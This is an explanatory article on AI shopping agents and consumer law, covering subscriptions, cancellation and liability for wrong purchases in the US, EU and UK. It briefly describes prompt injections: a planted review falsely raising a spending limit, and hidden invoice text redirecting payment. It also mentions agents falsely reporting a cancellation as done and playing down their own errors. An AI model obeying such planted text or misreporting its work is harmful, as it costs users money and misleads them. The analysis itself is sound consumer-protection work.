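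Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, reports that 29% of consumers consulted in the EU often had a free trial turn into a paid subscription without realising it. In *Selling Subscriptions* (2023), the economists Einav, Klopack and Mahoney found that people cancel much more often when their payment card is replaced and they have to decide again whether to keep the subscription. They estimated that inattention raises sellers' revenue by 14% to more than 200%, depending on the service.

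Some memberships are worth having. If this one also includes delivery that normally costs €4.99, it saves the user more than it costs with three orders a month, but not with two, which save €9.98. The agent can check how often the user has ordered from the shop.

A spending limit is little help here. The €50 order is within a €120 limit, and the shop can start the later payments with the stored card. A single-use payment token would block them, but a blocked payment doesn't end the membership, and the shop may still claim the user owes the fee.

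### Asking separately about the subscription

Approving the grinder shouldn't count as approving the membership. The agent should ask about the membership separately, even if the user normally lets it buy without confirmation: "The grinder costs €60. It's €50 if you join the shop's membership, which is free until 4 January and then €9.99 a month until you cancel. The membership would cost €109.89 in the first year. Should I join?" If the user doesn't clearly say yes, the agent should buy the grinder for €60 without joining.

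The rule for asking also implies that the agent should ask the user. With a 10% chance that the user forgets to cancel for a year, the expected loss is €10.99, while asking costs €0.50.

If the user wants only the discount, the agent should cancel as soon as doing so won't affect the order. Many services let a cancelled trial run to its end, but others stop it at once, so the agent has to read the terms before cancelling. If it postpones the cancellation, it should also put the date in the user's own calendar, because the agent's reminder may be lost when the user switches to another agent.

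Agent providers may have a reason to be less careful, because merchants often pay partners for each new trial. The conflict-of-interest clause in the Digital Fairness Act proposal would cover these payments.

### US rules after the end of "click to cancel"

The laws treat the grinder membership quite differently:

| | US federal law | California | UK, from January 2027 | EU proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
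| Reminder before the free month ends | No | No, only for trials of more than 31 days | Yes | Yes |
| New approval before the first charge | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cancellation | By a simple mechanism | Online, if the user signed up online | Straightforward, and online if the user signed up online | As easy as signing up |

The main federal law is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). If an online subscription continues until the consumer cancels, the merchant must disclose the important terms before collecting payment details, get the consumer's express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

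ROSCA doesn't address AI agents. If an agent joins the membership without mentioning the fee, the user can argue that they never gave informed consent. The merchant can reply that it disclosed everything to the agent the user chose. A record of the user's separate consent would protect both of them.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to go further with its "click to cancel" rule of October 2024, which would have required merchants to make cancelling as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before its main provisions were due to take effect, because the FTC had skipped a required preliminary analysis of costs and benefits. In early 2026, the agency asked for comments on a possible new rule. That process has several stages, and in the meantime the FTC relies on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA).

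ROSCA can still be expensive for merchants. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the FTC's case over Prime, without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement comprised a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. A judge had already found that the company broke the law by collecting payment details before it disclosed Prime's terms. Merchants that sell to agents could easily repeat this mistake, since an agent may have card details ready to submit immediately.

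California's renewal law is stricter than ROSCA. Since July 2025 it has required express affirmative consent to the renewal terms. Merchants must keep proof of that consent for at least three years and send a reminder every year. But a merchant can avoid the end-of-trial reminder by keeping the trial to 31 days or less, as the grinder shop does.

### UK rules from January 2027

The UK's new subscription rules are in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, but they don't apply yet. According to Subscription Compass' *Free trial to paid subscription rules in the UK*, the government has announced that they will start in January 2027 but hasn't set the exact date. Some details are in draft regulations and guidance that could change.

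Before the user signs up for a trial, the merchant will have to state that the trial turns into a paid contract, when the first charge is due and how much it will be. The merchant will also have to send a reminder early enough for the user to decide and cancel. As with delay notices, the agent should forward this reminder immediately.

The Act also gives the consumer a new 14-day cancellation period when a trial becomes paid, and again when a contract renews for a year or more. This would help a user who first learns of the grinder membership from the January card statement.

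EU consumers usually don't get that second chance. According to Inside Privacy, the Court of Justice of the EU confirmed in case C-565/22 that merchants must already explain before sign-up that payment will follow the trial unless the consumer cancels. The court also ruled that a consumer who was clearly told this has only one right of withdrawal. For the grinder membership, that right would expire on 19 December, more than two weeks before the first charge.

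### What the EU proposal would change

Article 20 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act would close most of this gap. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid* that the merchant would have to send a reminder and the consumer would have to actively accept the paid contract. If the user ignored the message about the grinder membership, the membership would end on 4 January.

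According to *EU plant Digital Fairness Act* (Bergmann, 2026), the proposed law would require merchants to give notice before every automatic renewal, let consumers cancel in a few clicks and make a human available on request. It would also ban preselected extras, which often tricked both people and agents in *SusBench*.

The proposal may have a loophole, because Article 20 covers free trials and a first month for €1 isn't free. A merchant that charged €1 could argue that it needs no new approval before raising the price to €9.99, although the renewal notice might still apply. The law firm Freshfields reports that 40% of consumers had experienced unexpected price increases after a promotional period because the merchant's information was unclear. The UK Act avoids the loophole by covering contracts that start free of charge or at a set rate. Parliament and the Council could close it by requiring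 approval before any introductory price goes up.

Publishers want to keep asking for payment details at the start of a trial. News Media Europe (2025), which represents them, argues that this prevents repeated trials, keeps out bots and makes it easier to continue as a subscriber. The first two arguments get stronger when an agent can open a new trial every month. They justify checking who the customer is, but not charging someone who hasn't agreed to pay. News Media Europe also accepts that moving from free to paid should depend on explicit consent.

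Agents create another problem for Article 20. Article 26 would let a user turn off confirmation. If that choice also covered the end of a trial, the agent could accept the paid contract for the user, who would be no better off than with automatic conversion. The final law should therefore require users to accept the paid contract themselves.

Frequent notices could also become a nuisance. A household with ten monthly subscriptions would get 120 renewal notices a year. *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (Busch, Fletcher and Ledger, 2026) recommends adapting subscription rules to the type of product and the length of the renewal. Apple and TikTok were among the companies that supported the project, but the recommendation is sensible regardless, since forgetting an annual renewal costs far more than forgetting a monthly one.

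Some countries already require merchants to notify customers before longer contracts renew. According to ECC-Net, the network of European Consumer Centres, French law requires merchants to announce a renewal between one and three months ahead, and Italian law requires a written reminder at least 30 days ahead. An agent can forward notices about annual renewals and price increases immediately and collect the rest in a monthly list.

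### Finding the contract and the cost of leaving

A request such as "cancel the photo thing" may refer to several contracts. The agent can search order emails and card statements, then check who sold the subscription. If the user subscribed through an app store, the software company often can't cancel it, and deleting the app doesn't end the contract. Busch and colleagues want the law to consider the whole "subscription stack", including app stores, payment services and subscription management tools.

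Next, the agent has to find the notice period, the minimum term and any fee for leaving early. Suppose the photo software costs €24 a month on a one-year contract, and the fee for leaving early is half of the remaining payments. With eight payments left, the user can leave now for €96 or switch off the renewal and pay €192 for eight more months of use. "Cancel" could mean either, so the agent should ask which one the user wants.

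The agent should also explain what else the user will lose by cancelling. Cancelling photo storage may delete the pictures, and cancelling a phone contract may mean losing the number. The agent shouldn't cancel a service just because the user hasn't opened it for two months, since some people pay for a backup they hope never to need.

The approval request can be short: "Cancel the photo plan now for a €96 fee, or let it run until 4 August for €192? Either way, download your pictures first." After the user chooses, the agent needs to ask again only if the merchant's page shows a different fee or end date.

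### How merchants make cancelling harder

The FTC's complaint against Amazon described a cancellation process with four pages, six clicks and fifteen options. Amazon employees called it "Iliad", after Homer's long poem about the Trojan War. In 2025 the FTC accused Uber of making some subscribers go through as many as 23 screens and 32 actions to cancel, which Uber disputes. These are extreme cases, but obstruction is common. In 2024 consumer authorities from several countries examined 642 subscription websites and apps and found at least one possibly manipulative design on nearly 76% of them.

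There is little public evidence on how often agents succeed in cancelling subscriptions, but shopping tests give some idea of what goes wrong. In *DECEPTICON*, manipulative designs worked on agents about twice as often as on people, and cancellation pages use many of the same tricks. For example, a large "Continue" button may keep the membership, while the link that ends it is in small grey text. An agent may also report success after the first of four pages, or choose "pause" instead of "cancel" because it comes first.

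Agents have an advantage in long cancellation processes because they can continue for an hour with little burden on the user, who might otherwise give up after the tenth screen. The agent provider should test this on real cancellation pages and count an attempt as successful only when the charges stop.

The law makes cancelling easier in some countries than in others. EU guidance already says that unsubscribing should be as easy as subscribing, and Amazon simplified its European cancellation process after talks with consumer authorities, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU Digital Fairness Act unpacked* (2025). Germany and France go further and require a cancellation button. If a German merchant doesn't provide one, the consumer can end the contract at any time without notice. An agent that can't find the button should save a copy of the page and send the cancellation by email, because the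 missing button may mean the user doesn't have to give notice.

Osborne Clarke would prefer clearer guidance on the existing rules over new obligations. Guidance would be quicker, but the Amazon and Uber cases suggest that large companies design these processes deliberately. A required button is also easier for an agent to find and for an authority to check than a general duty to be fair.

### Whether a merchant can insist on the human

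A merchant may tell an agent, "We can only discuss this with the account holder." This caution is reasonable because a stranger with access to the user's email could cancel their phone contract, or an agent could confuse two accounts. The merchant may also have to warn the user about losing data.

None of this requires a conversation, because a one-time code sent to the user's phone shows that the account holder agrees, and the same message can contain the warning. German cancellation buttons don't even need a code. The form asks for details such as the customer's name, the contract and the end date, and German courts have objected to merchants that make customers log in to reach the button.

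The laws described above are unclear on whether a merchant must deal with an agent. As with a withdrawal, the most natural reading is that the agent only delivers the user's message. William Fry, writing in Legal 500, sees a similar premise in the Digital Fairness Act proposal, under which an agent that follows a consumer's instructions acts for the consumer. People have used other services this way for years, such as Rocket Money, an American budgeting app that cancels subscriptions for its customers.

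The proposed right to reach a human would belong to the consumer, who could use it when a chatbot doesn't help. It wouldn't entitle merchants to demand a phone call, though they might cite it to justify one. Busch and colleagues suggest limiting the right to contracts above a certain value so that it doesn't overburden small companies. That limit would make little sense if the right were meant to let merchants speak to their customers.

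The argument against a merchant is strongest if it let the agent sign the user up. A shop that accepts an agent's click for a €9.99 membership and then requires a phone call to end it has made leaving harder than joining. According to the Belgian broadcaster BRF's *EU-Kommission will Online-Abos leichter kündbar machen*, the proposal aims to prevent this. A merchant that bans agents from its whole site has a better case, especially if it has security problems with bots. It should still accept a cancellation that the agent writes and the user sends.

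If the merchant still refuses, the agent should send a written cancellation in the user's name, with the contract number and date. It shouldn't pretend to be the user on the phone, but should tell the user that the merchant wants to speak to them. The user can then decide whether making a short call is easier than arguing about the law.

### Retention offers

Many merchants respond to a cancellation with a retention offer, such as a discount for staying. Suppose the grinder shop offers three months at €4.99 a month, after which the price returns to €9.99. A user who wanted to leave would pay €14.97 for something they don't want, even though the offer looks like a saving of €15. If they then forget to cancel, they would pay another €29.97 over the next three months.

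An agent cancelling a subscription should have permission to refuse discounts offered to keep the customer but not to accept them, because accepting one means agreeing to new recurring charges. It can avoid unnecessary interruptions by asking the user in advance whether they would stay for a lower price. If the user says "only below €5, and only if I can leave at any time", the agent can relay only the offers that meet those terms. It should normally finish the cancellation before relaying an offer, since merchants often repeat their offers to former customers.

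California allows merchants to make an offer during an online cancellation if they show a prominent button for completing the cancellation at the same time. This is a reasonable compromise because a user who is leaving over the price may want a discount, and everyone else can ignore the offer.

The merchant's offer may come from an AI agent that negotiates. The user's agent only needs to refuse once, politely, without arguing or giving a reason for leaving. The more of the merchant's messages it reads, the more chances the merchant has to influence it. If the merchant claims cancelling will trigger a fee the agent hasn't seen before, the agent should look for the fee in the original contract and ask the user before continuing.

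Agents could also threaten every month to cancel each subscription just to collect discounts. This might work for the first users, but merchants would soon stop offering the discounts or raise the normal price. An agent should threaten to cancel only if the user is willing to do so.

### Proof and further charges

The agent should save a confirmation that names the subscription, the cancellation date and the date of the last charge, because a message saying "We've received your request" doesn't prove that the contract has ended. If no such confirmation arrives within a day, the agent should write to the merchant and ask for one. Like a withdrawal acknowledgement, the confirmation should also go to the user's own email address.

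After a cancellation, the agent should check the card statement for further charges. If the user cancels the grinder membership on 20 February 2027 and it ends on 4 March, the agent should check on 5 March and again a month later. One more payment may be legitimate if the contract has a notice period. Replacing the card may not stop other charges, because card networks can pass the new number to merchants that have the old one on file.

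If a wrong charge appears, the agent should send the merchant the cancellation confirmation and ask for a refund, and contact the card issuer only if that fails. For an annual subscription, the charge may not appear until almost a year after the cancellation, so the agent provider needs to keep the confirmation at least that long. An agent that can't see the card statement should tell the user which date to check.

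## Wrong or unauthorised purchases and who pays

Suppose a user in the US asks an agent for an office chair and sets a limit of $300, but the agent spends $480. A European user could usually withdraw from the purchase within 14 days. An American may have bought from a shop that accepts no returns, and then somebody has to bear the loss. Who that is depends largely on what went wrong:

- Unclear request: The user typed "two chairs, up to $300" and meant the total. The agent read it as a limit per chair and bought two at $240 each.
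- Agent error: The agent compared the limit with the price of a cheaper version of the chair.
- False listing: The shop promised a $200 rebate that doesn't exist, so the agent treated a $480 chair as costing $280.
- Injected instruction: A planted review told AI assistants that the user had raised the limit to $500.
- Stolen account: A thief logged in to the user's agent account and ordered a $480 chair to another address.

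In each case, the user needs to know whether the contract is binding and whether the bank has to reverse the payment. The answers can differ. If the shop lied about the rebate, for example, the user can probably cancel the contract even though the payment counts as authorised.

### Limits the merchant can't see

If a human assistant had bought the chair, a court would first look at actual authority, meaning what the user allowed the assistant to do. A $480 order exceeds that authority. But the contract can still bind the user through apparent authority, if the user's own conduct gave the merchant good reason to believe the assistant could place the order. A private limit doesn't protect the user from a merchant that had no way of knowing about it.

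An AI agent has no legal personality, so a court would have to apply these rules by analogy or treat the agent as the user's tool. If the agent is a tool, the user is in much the same position as someone who clicks the wrong button. Either way, the outcome depends mainly on what the merchant knew. AP2 hides the user's maximum price from most merchants, so if the credential provider fails to enforce that limit, a merchant can truthfully say it never knew there was one.

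### Statutes and model rules on automated contracts

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model text from 1999, is now law in every US state except New York. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract. Ohio's version, which Trellis' *Automated transaction* reproduces, applies "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". The user therefore can't escape the $480 contract just because nobody looked at the order. In their commentary, the drafters describe an electronic agent as a tool of the person who uses it, but they also anticipate software that acts autonomously and leave courts room to adapt.

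Section 10 lets an individual undo a mistaken order only if they made the error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a shop's checkout, and it gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must also report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods and not have benefited from them. This can help a person who types 11 instead of 1, but probably not one whose own agent makes the mistake, because that person hasn't made an error in dealing with the shop.

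The general law of mistake then applies, and it usually releases a buyer only if the seller knew or should have known about the mistake. Singapore's highest court applied that rule to software in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange led to automated trades at about 250 times the market price. The majority examined what the programmer of the profiting trader's software had known, found that he hadn't known of any mistake, and refused to treat the trades as void. A US court wouldn't have to follow this ruling, but a merchant with an automated checkout could make the same argument about the chair.

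The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* from UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, was the subject of a UN General Assembly resolution in December 2024, but it has no legal force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, Article 7 attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. An unexpected outcome alone doesn't change this. Under Article 8, however, the other party can't rely on an action that the user couldn't reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This exception might cover an order for 48 chairs to a private flat, but an order for one $480 chair would look normal to the seller.

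The European Law Institute's rules are also only a model. Its members adopted them on 15 April 2025 as a framework for AI applications in consumer transactions (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). Busch and Rodriguez de las Heras were two of the four professors who led the work. In a set of slides, Rodriguez de las Heras (2025) lists the institute's broader principles for automated decisions, one of which allocates risks to the "operator". In the chair case, that would help the user if the operator is the agent provider, but not if it is the person who set the agent to work.

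Under existing US law, the contract would probably bind the user after an unclear request or an agent error, because the merchant had no reason to suspect anything. The false rebate is a misrepresentation, which normally lets the user cancel. If the merchant planted the review containing the injected instruction, it can't credibly claim to have trusted the order, but it probably can if a malicious reviewer planted it without the merchant's knowledge. An order from the stolen account creates no contract with the user, since neither the user nor anyone with authority placed it.

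### When a US payment counts as unauthorised

US law treats debit and credit cards differently. Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from a consumer's account, while Regulation Z covers credit cards:

| | Debit card or transfer (Regulation E) | Credit card (Regulation Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payment | Someone else makes it without actual authority, and the consumer gets no benefit | Someone else makes it without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the consumer gets no benefit |
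| Most the consumer can lose | $50 if they report a lost or stolen card or login within two business days of noticing, otherwise $500. There is no cap on later transfers if they wait more than 60 days after a statement shows the first | $50 |
| Dispute over the goods themselves | Not covered | Covered in some cases, such as goods not delivered as agreed |

These caps help a user whose account was stolen. Suppose a thief orders a $480 chair on Monday with the debit card stored in the agent account. The user notices that day but doesn't tell the bank. The thief orders a second chair on Thursday, and the user finally reports the theft on Friday. The user may have to pay $50 of the first order and $450 of the second. Calling the bank on Wednesday would have kept the loss to $50. In practice the user often loses nothing, because the major card networks voluntarily promise that cardholders won't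 be liable for unauthorised payments.

The caps don't apply if the law treats the payment as authorised, and a user who gives an agent access to a card may already have authorised whatever the agent does with it. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that Regulation E presumes a transfer is authorised if the consumer supplied the credentials for an agent to make payments, even if the agent goes beyond what the consumer intended. The regulation's official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds the consumer's permission. The consumer has to pay unless they have told the bank that this person may no longer make transfers. For credit cards, the broad idea of apparent authority arguably leads to the same result.

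The user can argue that both rules cover giving a card to a person, and that software isn't one. But the bank could reply that the user gave the card to the agent provider, which is a legal person. The bank also can't enforce a limit it hasn't seen, and PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised. Until a court or regulator decides otherwise, a US user should assume that an agent's overspending counts as authorised.

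An injected instruction might instead make the agent leak the card number rather than buy the chair. A payment is generally unauthorised when a criminal makes it with card details obtained by fraud. The same planted review could therefore leave the user with a $480 bill or no bill, depending on whether the agent or the criminal made the payment.

Under Regulation Z, a user who paid by credit card can also dispute the charge, normally within 60 days of the statement, if they didn't accept the goods or the goods didn't arrive as agreed. Using the chair would weaken a claim that the user never accepted it, so it is safer to leave it in its box.

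### Consent under EU and UK payment law

The EU's 2015 Payment Services Directive treats a payment as authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with their bank. Otherwise, the bank normally has to refund the money by the end of the next business day. After the theft of a card or login, the payer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or £35 under the matching UK rules. This cap doesn't apply if the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The payer has to report the payment without undue delay and within 13 months.

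Consent can cover future payments, as RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* explains, but the rules don't make clear how far it extends. In the security think tank's example, a small business's agent settles routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster sends an invoice with new bank details in hidden text, and the agent pays the fraudster. The bank can argue that the owner authorised the agent to settle invoices, while the owner can reply that permission to pay known suppliers doesn't extend to paying a stranger.

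Pinsent Masons sees the same difficulty with a user who gives an agent £100 a month, because the user doesn't specifically authorise any single payment. Whether a payment was authorised may often depend on the "form agreed" with the bank. If the user set the $300 limit on a virtual card or in a mandate that the bank accepts, a $480 payment lacks the agreed form of consent, and the bank should have refused it. If the limit exists only in a chat with the agent, the bank never agreed to it. Setting the limit with the bank therefore gives the user a stronger legal position as well as better technical protection.

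The user's own conduct can also affect who pays. Malcolm Dowden, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, points to the combined effect of the UK rules on consent, following the issuer's terms and liability for unauthorised payments. A user who typed a banking password into an agent may have broken the bank's terms, and the bank could argue that this was grossly negligent. Agent providers shouldn't ask for such passwords when a virtual card or token would do.

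EU and UK law also provide a refund for some authorised payments that a merchant starts or that go through the merchant, including card payments. The user must have authorised the payment without knowing the exact amount, the amount must be higher than they could reasonably have expected, and they must claim within eight weeks. This seems to fit an autonomous purchase well, since a user who set a limit of €300 could hardly have expected a charge of €480. But the bank could reply that the agent knew the exact amount and accepted it for the user, and the law doesn't say whose knowledge counts.

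UK banks also have to reimburse many victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks someone into making a bank transfer. The scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses, but not card payments. Its definition requires the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and RUSI notes that the rules don't specify how this applies when the fraudster deceives software. The business in the invoice example might therefore get nothing from either scheme. A sensible reading would treat deceiving the agent as deceiving its user, and the same should apply to misleading web designs.

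The new Payment Services Regulation may settle some of this. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional deal on it in November 2025, but it has a transition period of more than a year, so the 2015 directive still governs payments made in late 2026. The Fine Print (2026), a blog on payments law, reports that the new rules would make technical service providers liable for direct losses, up to the value of each affected transaction, if they fail to support strong customer authentication. The term covers companies that support payment services without holding the money, which could include some agent providers. This liability wouldn't help the user if the authentication worked but the agent chose the wrong chair.

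The UK is at an earlier stage. The government's *Modernising payment services regulation*, a consultation that closed on 6 October 2026, asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating for agents. Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators may split authorisation into stages, starting with the user's permission for the agent to act within specified limits. This would help if the bank had to check the limits, but could make things worse if the first stage counted as consent to everything that followed.

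### Chargebacks for an agent's mistake

A user may also get the money back through a chargeback, which follows the card network's rules rather than payment law. Card networks traditionally group disputes into fraud, faulty authorisation, processing errors and problems with the goods or the refund. If an agent misunderstands its user and buys the wrong chair, and the chair arrives as described, the dispute fits none of these categories.

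Treating agent orders like any other card payment helps a user whose chair arrives broken, but it doesn't give users grounds to complain about the agent, so they will probably be tempted to report fraud instead. *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, predicts that dissatisfied consumers will try returns or chargebacks when an agent makes a mistake, with costs for issuers and merchants.

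These are the likely answers for the US user if the merchant knew nothing about the limit:

| Cause | Does the contract bind the user? | Is the payment unauthorised? | Honest ground for a chargeback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear request | Yes | No | None |
| Agent error | Probably | Probably not | None |
| False listing | Yes, until the user cancels it | No | Misleading description |
| Injected instruction | Probably, unless the merchant planted it | Probably not | Depends on who planted it |
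| Stolen account | No | Yes | Fraud |

UK credit cards offer stronger protection against a bad merchant. Under section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act, the card issuer shares liability for a merchant's breach of contract or misrepresentation if the item costs more than £100 and no more than £30,000. A UK user could therefore claim against the issuer over the false rebate. The consumer organisation Which? warns that a bank may deny such claims if a shopping agent acts as a middleman, because the law requires a direct link between the borrower, the lender and the supplier. The bank's argument is weak if the shop charged the card, but stronger if the agent provider took the money and paid the shop. Agent providers can avoid the problem by not handling the payment.

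### American Express's cover for agent errors

American Express has promised to fill the gap for agent errors. American Express announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection on 14 April 2026 and called it an industry first. It described the cover as coming "in the future". American Express' *The next generation of commerce* gives these conditions:

- The card is a US credit card from American Express.
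- The agent is registered with American Express and uses its developer kit.
- American Express has received the purchase request that the cardholder authenticated.
- The purchase deviates from that request.
- The cardholder has first started a return with the merchant, where that is possible.

For the $480 chair, American Express would need an authenticated request that states the $300 limit. It could then cover the full price and other reasonable costs caused directly by the error, such as return postage. The terms don't mention prompt injection, but a purchase that deviates from the request seems to qualify whatever the cause.

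Requests that nobody can verify may not qualify, and American Express gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. A user who asked for "a really nice chair for up to $300" could prove that $480 was too much, but not that a $290 chair wasn't nice enough. Agents therefore have another reason to turn vague wishes into criteria that the user can approve. The unclear request for two chairs is harder to judge because the answer depends on how the agent worded the limit when the user authenticated it.

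The scheme puts the loss on a company that can spread it over many customers, and its conditions prevent users from inventing a limit after the purchase. But it is a voluntary promise that American Express can change at any time, and the company had not published the full terms when it set out these conditions. An agent shouldn't take more risks just because such cover might exist.

### What the merchant owes

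A merchant is responsible for what it sells and says, but not for the user's limit. If the chair is faulty, the usual remedies apply even if the agent should never have bought it. In the UK, the consumer has 30 days to reject faulty goods. After that, the merchant generally gets one chance to repair or replace the chair before the consumer can demand a price reduction or return it. EU law also puts repair or replacement first in most cases.

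An agent can strengthen the user's legal position by telling the merchant what a product is for. In the UK, goods must normally be fit for any particular purpose that the consumer told the merchant about before buying. EU law has a similar rule if the merchant accepted that purpose. If the agent writes "the user weighs 140 kg" and the merchant's assistant recommends a chair rated for 110 kg, the user has a claim they wouldn't have had if the agent had bought the chair without mentioning their weight.

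The false rebate gives the user a claim for misrepresentation. EU countries must also give consumers remedies for unfair commercial practices, including compensation and, where appropriate, a price reduction or an end to the contract. It shouldn't matter that only the agent read about the rebate, though courts have yet to confirm this.

Merchants also can't blame their own software. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger because its chatbot had given him wrong information about refunds. The CMA's UK guidance, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (9 March 2026), applies the same principle even if another company supplied the agent.

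In one of the CMA's examples, a business uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The business has to design the agent around customers' legal rights and its own returns policy, and an experienced person has to review the agent's decisions regularly. If the merchant's agent rejects a valid return of the chair because it overlooked an extended returns period, the merchant has to correct the problem quickly. The user's agent should in that case quote the policy and ask for a human review.

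### What the agent provider owes

Another example in the CMA's guidance is close to a purchasing agent. A comparison service's AI agent asks customers what they want and recommends the cheapest matching deals. The results must be accurate and match the customer's criteria. The service must also disclose how much of the market it searched, how it ranks results and any links with suppliers. If the agent keeps suggesting deals that don't match, the business must fix the problem quickly.

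In the chair example, this means a provider can't advertise a spending limit and then let its agent ignore it. The CMA may fine a business and force it to compensate consumers. A single $480 mistake is unlikely to attract the CMA's attention, but a provider that learned of hundreds and changed nothing would run a serious risk of enforcement.

The CMA's second paper of 9 March, the research report *Agentic AI and consumers*, looks at how agents could affect consumers and how the law applies. *Custobots and consumer law*, by the law firm Linklaters, describes the CMA's approach as research and guidance while the technology is still new, so the CMA isn't asking for a special law on who pays for an agent's mistakes.

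The law firm Cooley (2026) reads the guidance as making the business that deploys an agent responsible, rather than the company that designed or trained the model. If a small start-up builds a shopping agent on another company's model, the user should complain to the start-up. Large AI companies often have both roles. On 24 November 2026, when Meta launched Muse in the UK, the CMA (2026) stated that consumer law covers personal AI agents and that their terms must be fair.

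In the UK, a company that provides a paid service to consumers has to use reasonable care and skill. Ignoring a clear $300 limit would very likely breach that duty. The provider can't exclude the duty in its terms, although it may be able to cap its liability at the price of the service if the cap is fair. EU law requires a digital service to work as agreed and as consumers can reasonably expect, even if they provide personal data instead of paying. If it doesn't, the provider has to fix it, and the consumer may be able to get a price reduction or end the contract.

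These remedies don't match the loss well. A price reduction on a €20 subscription won't cover the price of an expensive chair, and a free agent has no price to reduce. The user needs damages, which in the EU depend mostly on national law. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which countries must apply from 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, but it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for an order that was too expensive.

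The damages would rarely be the full $480. If the shop takes the chair back for a 15% restocking fee and the user pays $35 in postage, the loss is

0.15 × $480 + $35 = $107.

If the user keeps the chair, they have something of value, so the most they can reasonably claim is usually the $180 above the limit. The user also has to keep the loss down, for example by returning the chair while the shop still accepts it.

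A provider that handles payments or credit may have further duties. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) said in November that technology companies may need its authorisation for activities such as payment services and credit broking. A company can't avoid this requirement by calling itself a technology provider. The provider of an agent that only finds a chair probably needs no authorisation, but it might if the agent also arranges an instalment loan for the chair. The FCA also wants financial firms to consider whether to accept payments from agents and what liabilities they would take on if they did.

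### Who should bear the loss

At the conference PYMNTS covered, an enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. The provider chose the model, can test it and can block a $480 payment with a line of ordinary code. The merchant, the bank and the user can't do any of this as easily.

The provider could also spread the loss across all orders. If one order in a thousand exceeds its limit and costs $180 to put right, that comes to 18 cents per order. The average agent order on Forter's network was $218, so a 2% commission would bring in $4.36 per order, enough to cover the losses until about 2.4% of orders exceeded their limits. A provider whose agent fails more often than that shouldn't let it buy without approval.

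Banks worry that the loss will end up with them. RUSI reports that Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, warned customers in October about "rogue agents" and a possible transfer of liability. Mike Lozanoff, who runs its merchant services, told the trade publication Payments Dive that it isn't clear who has to fix a purchase the user never asked for. Banks can fairly object to covering losses when an agent exceeds a limit they can't see. But they are also best placed to offer cards that make those limits visible to them, and they would have little reason to do so if they never had to pay.

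Merchants can argue that they delivered what the agent ordered. This argument is convincing when the agent made an error or the request was unclear, but not when the merchant advertised a false rebate or ignored planted text on its own pages. A rule that always made merchants pay would also encourage them to block agents.

The user should also bear some losses, such as when an agent reasonably interprets "two chairs, up to $300" in a way the user didn't intend, although a careful agent would have asked. If users could always blame the agent, some would do so to reverse purchases they regret. Requiring a recorded limit, as American Express does, deals with most of that problem. But a recorded limit doesn't help people who run free, open-source agents on their own computers, because they are in effect their own provider and there may be no other provider to pay them.

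UK Finance (2025), which represents the banks, argues against premature new regulation. But the law firm Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* points out that the government's plan for AI in financial services treats uncertainty over liability, consent and fraud as a material barrier to adoption. A narrow rule would be enough to start with. If a provider lets users set a limit and its agent exceeds it, the provider should refund the loss within days and be responsible for recovering the money from any dishonest merchant or fraudster. The user shouldn't have to find out which of them caused the mistake.

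### Where to complain first

If someone has stolen the account, the user should contact the card issuer immediately, since every day can increase the loss. The agent should also lock its stored payment methods and cancel any open mandates. For other wrong purchases, this order usually works best:

1. The merchant can cancel the order before it ships or accept a return, which often solves the whole problem. The agent should write at once, even if the cause is still unclear. American Express requires this step, and some US credit card claims require a good-faith attempt to settle with the merchant.
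2. The agent provider should pay for what remains, such as the $107 in restocking and postage.
3. The card issuer can help if there is an honest ground for a dispute, such as a false description or a missing refund. The agent should calculate the deadline on the first day and not let a slow merchant use it up.
4. A regulator or court comes last. The CMA can act against a company but doesn't normally settle individual complaints. In the UK, the free Financial Ombudsman Service can decide a dispute with a bank. Small claims courts can deal with the merchant or the agent provider.

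The message to the merchant can be short: "My shopping agent ordered this chair by mistake. It's unopened. Please cancel the order, or tell me how to return it and what you'll refund." It shouldn't claim that the chair is defective or that someone stole the card.

The second step creates a conflict of interest, because the agent has to help the user claim money from the company that runs it. It might play down its own mistake or suggest that the user was unclear. Providers should offer a complaint form that works without the agent and have a person who can approve refunds review the complaints.

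### Records that show what went wrong

The five causes can produce identical card statements, each with one charge of $480. The agent provider has to keep enough evidence to tell them apart:

| Record | What it can show |
|---|---|
| The user's exact request, limit and later changes | Whether the request was unclear or the agent ignored it |
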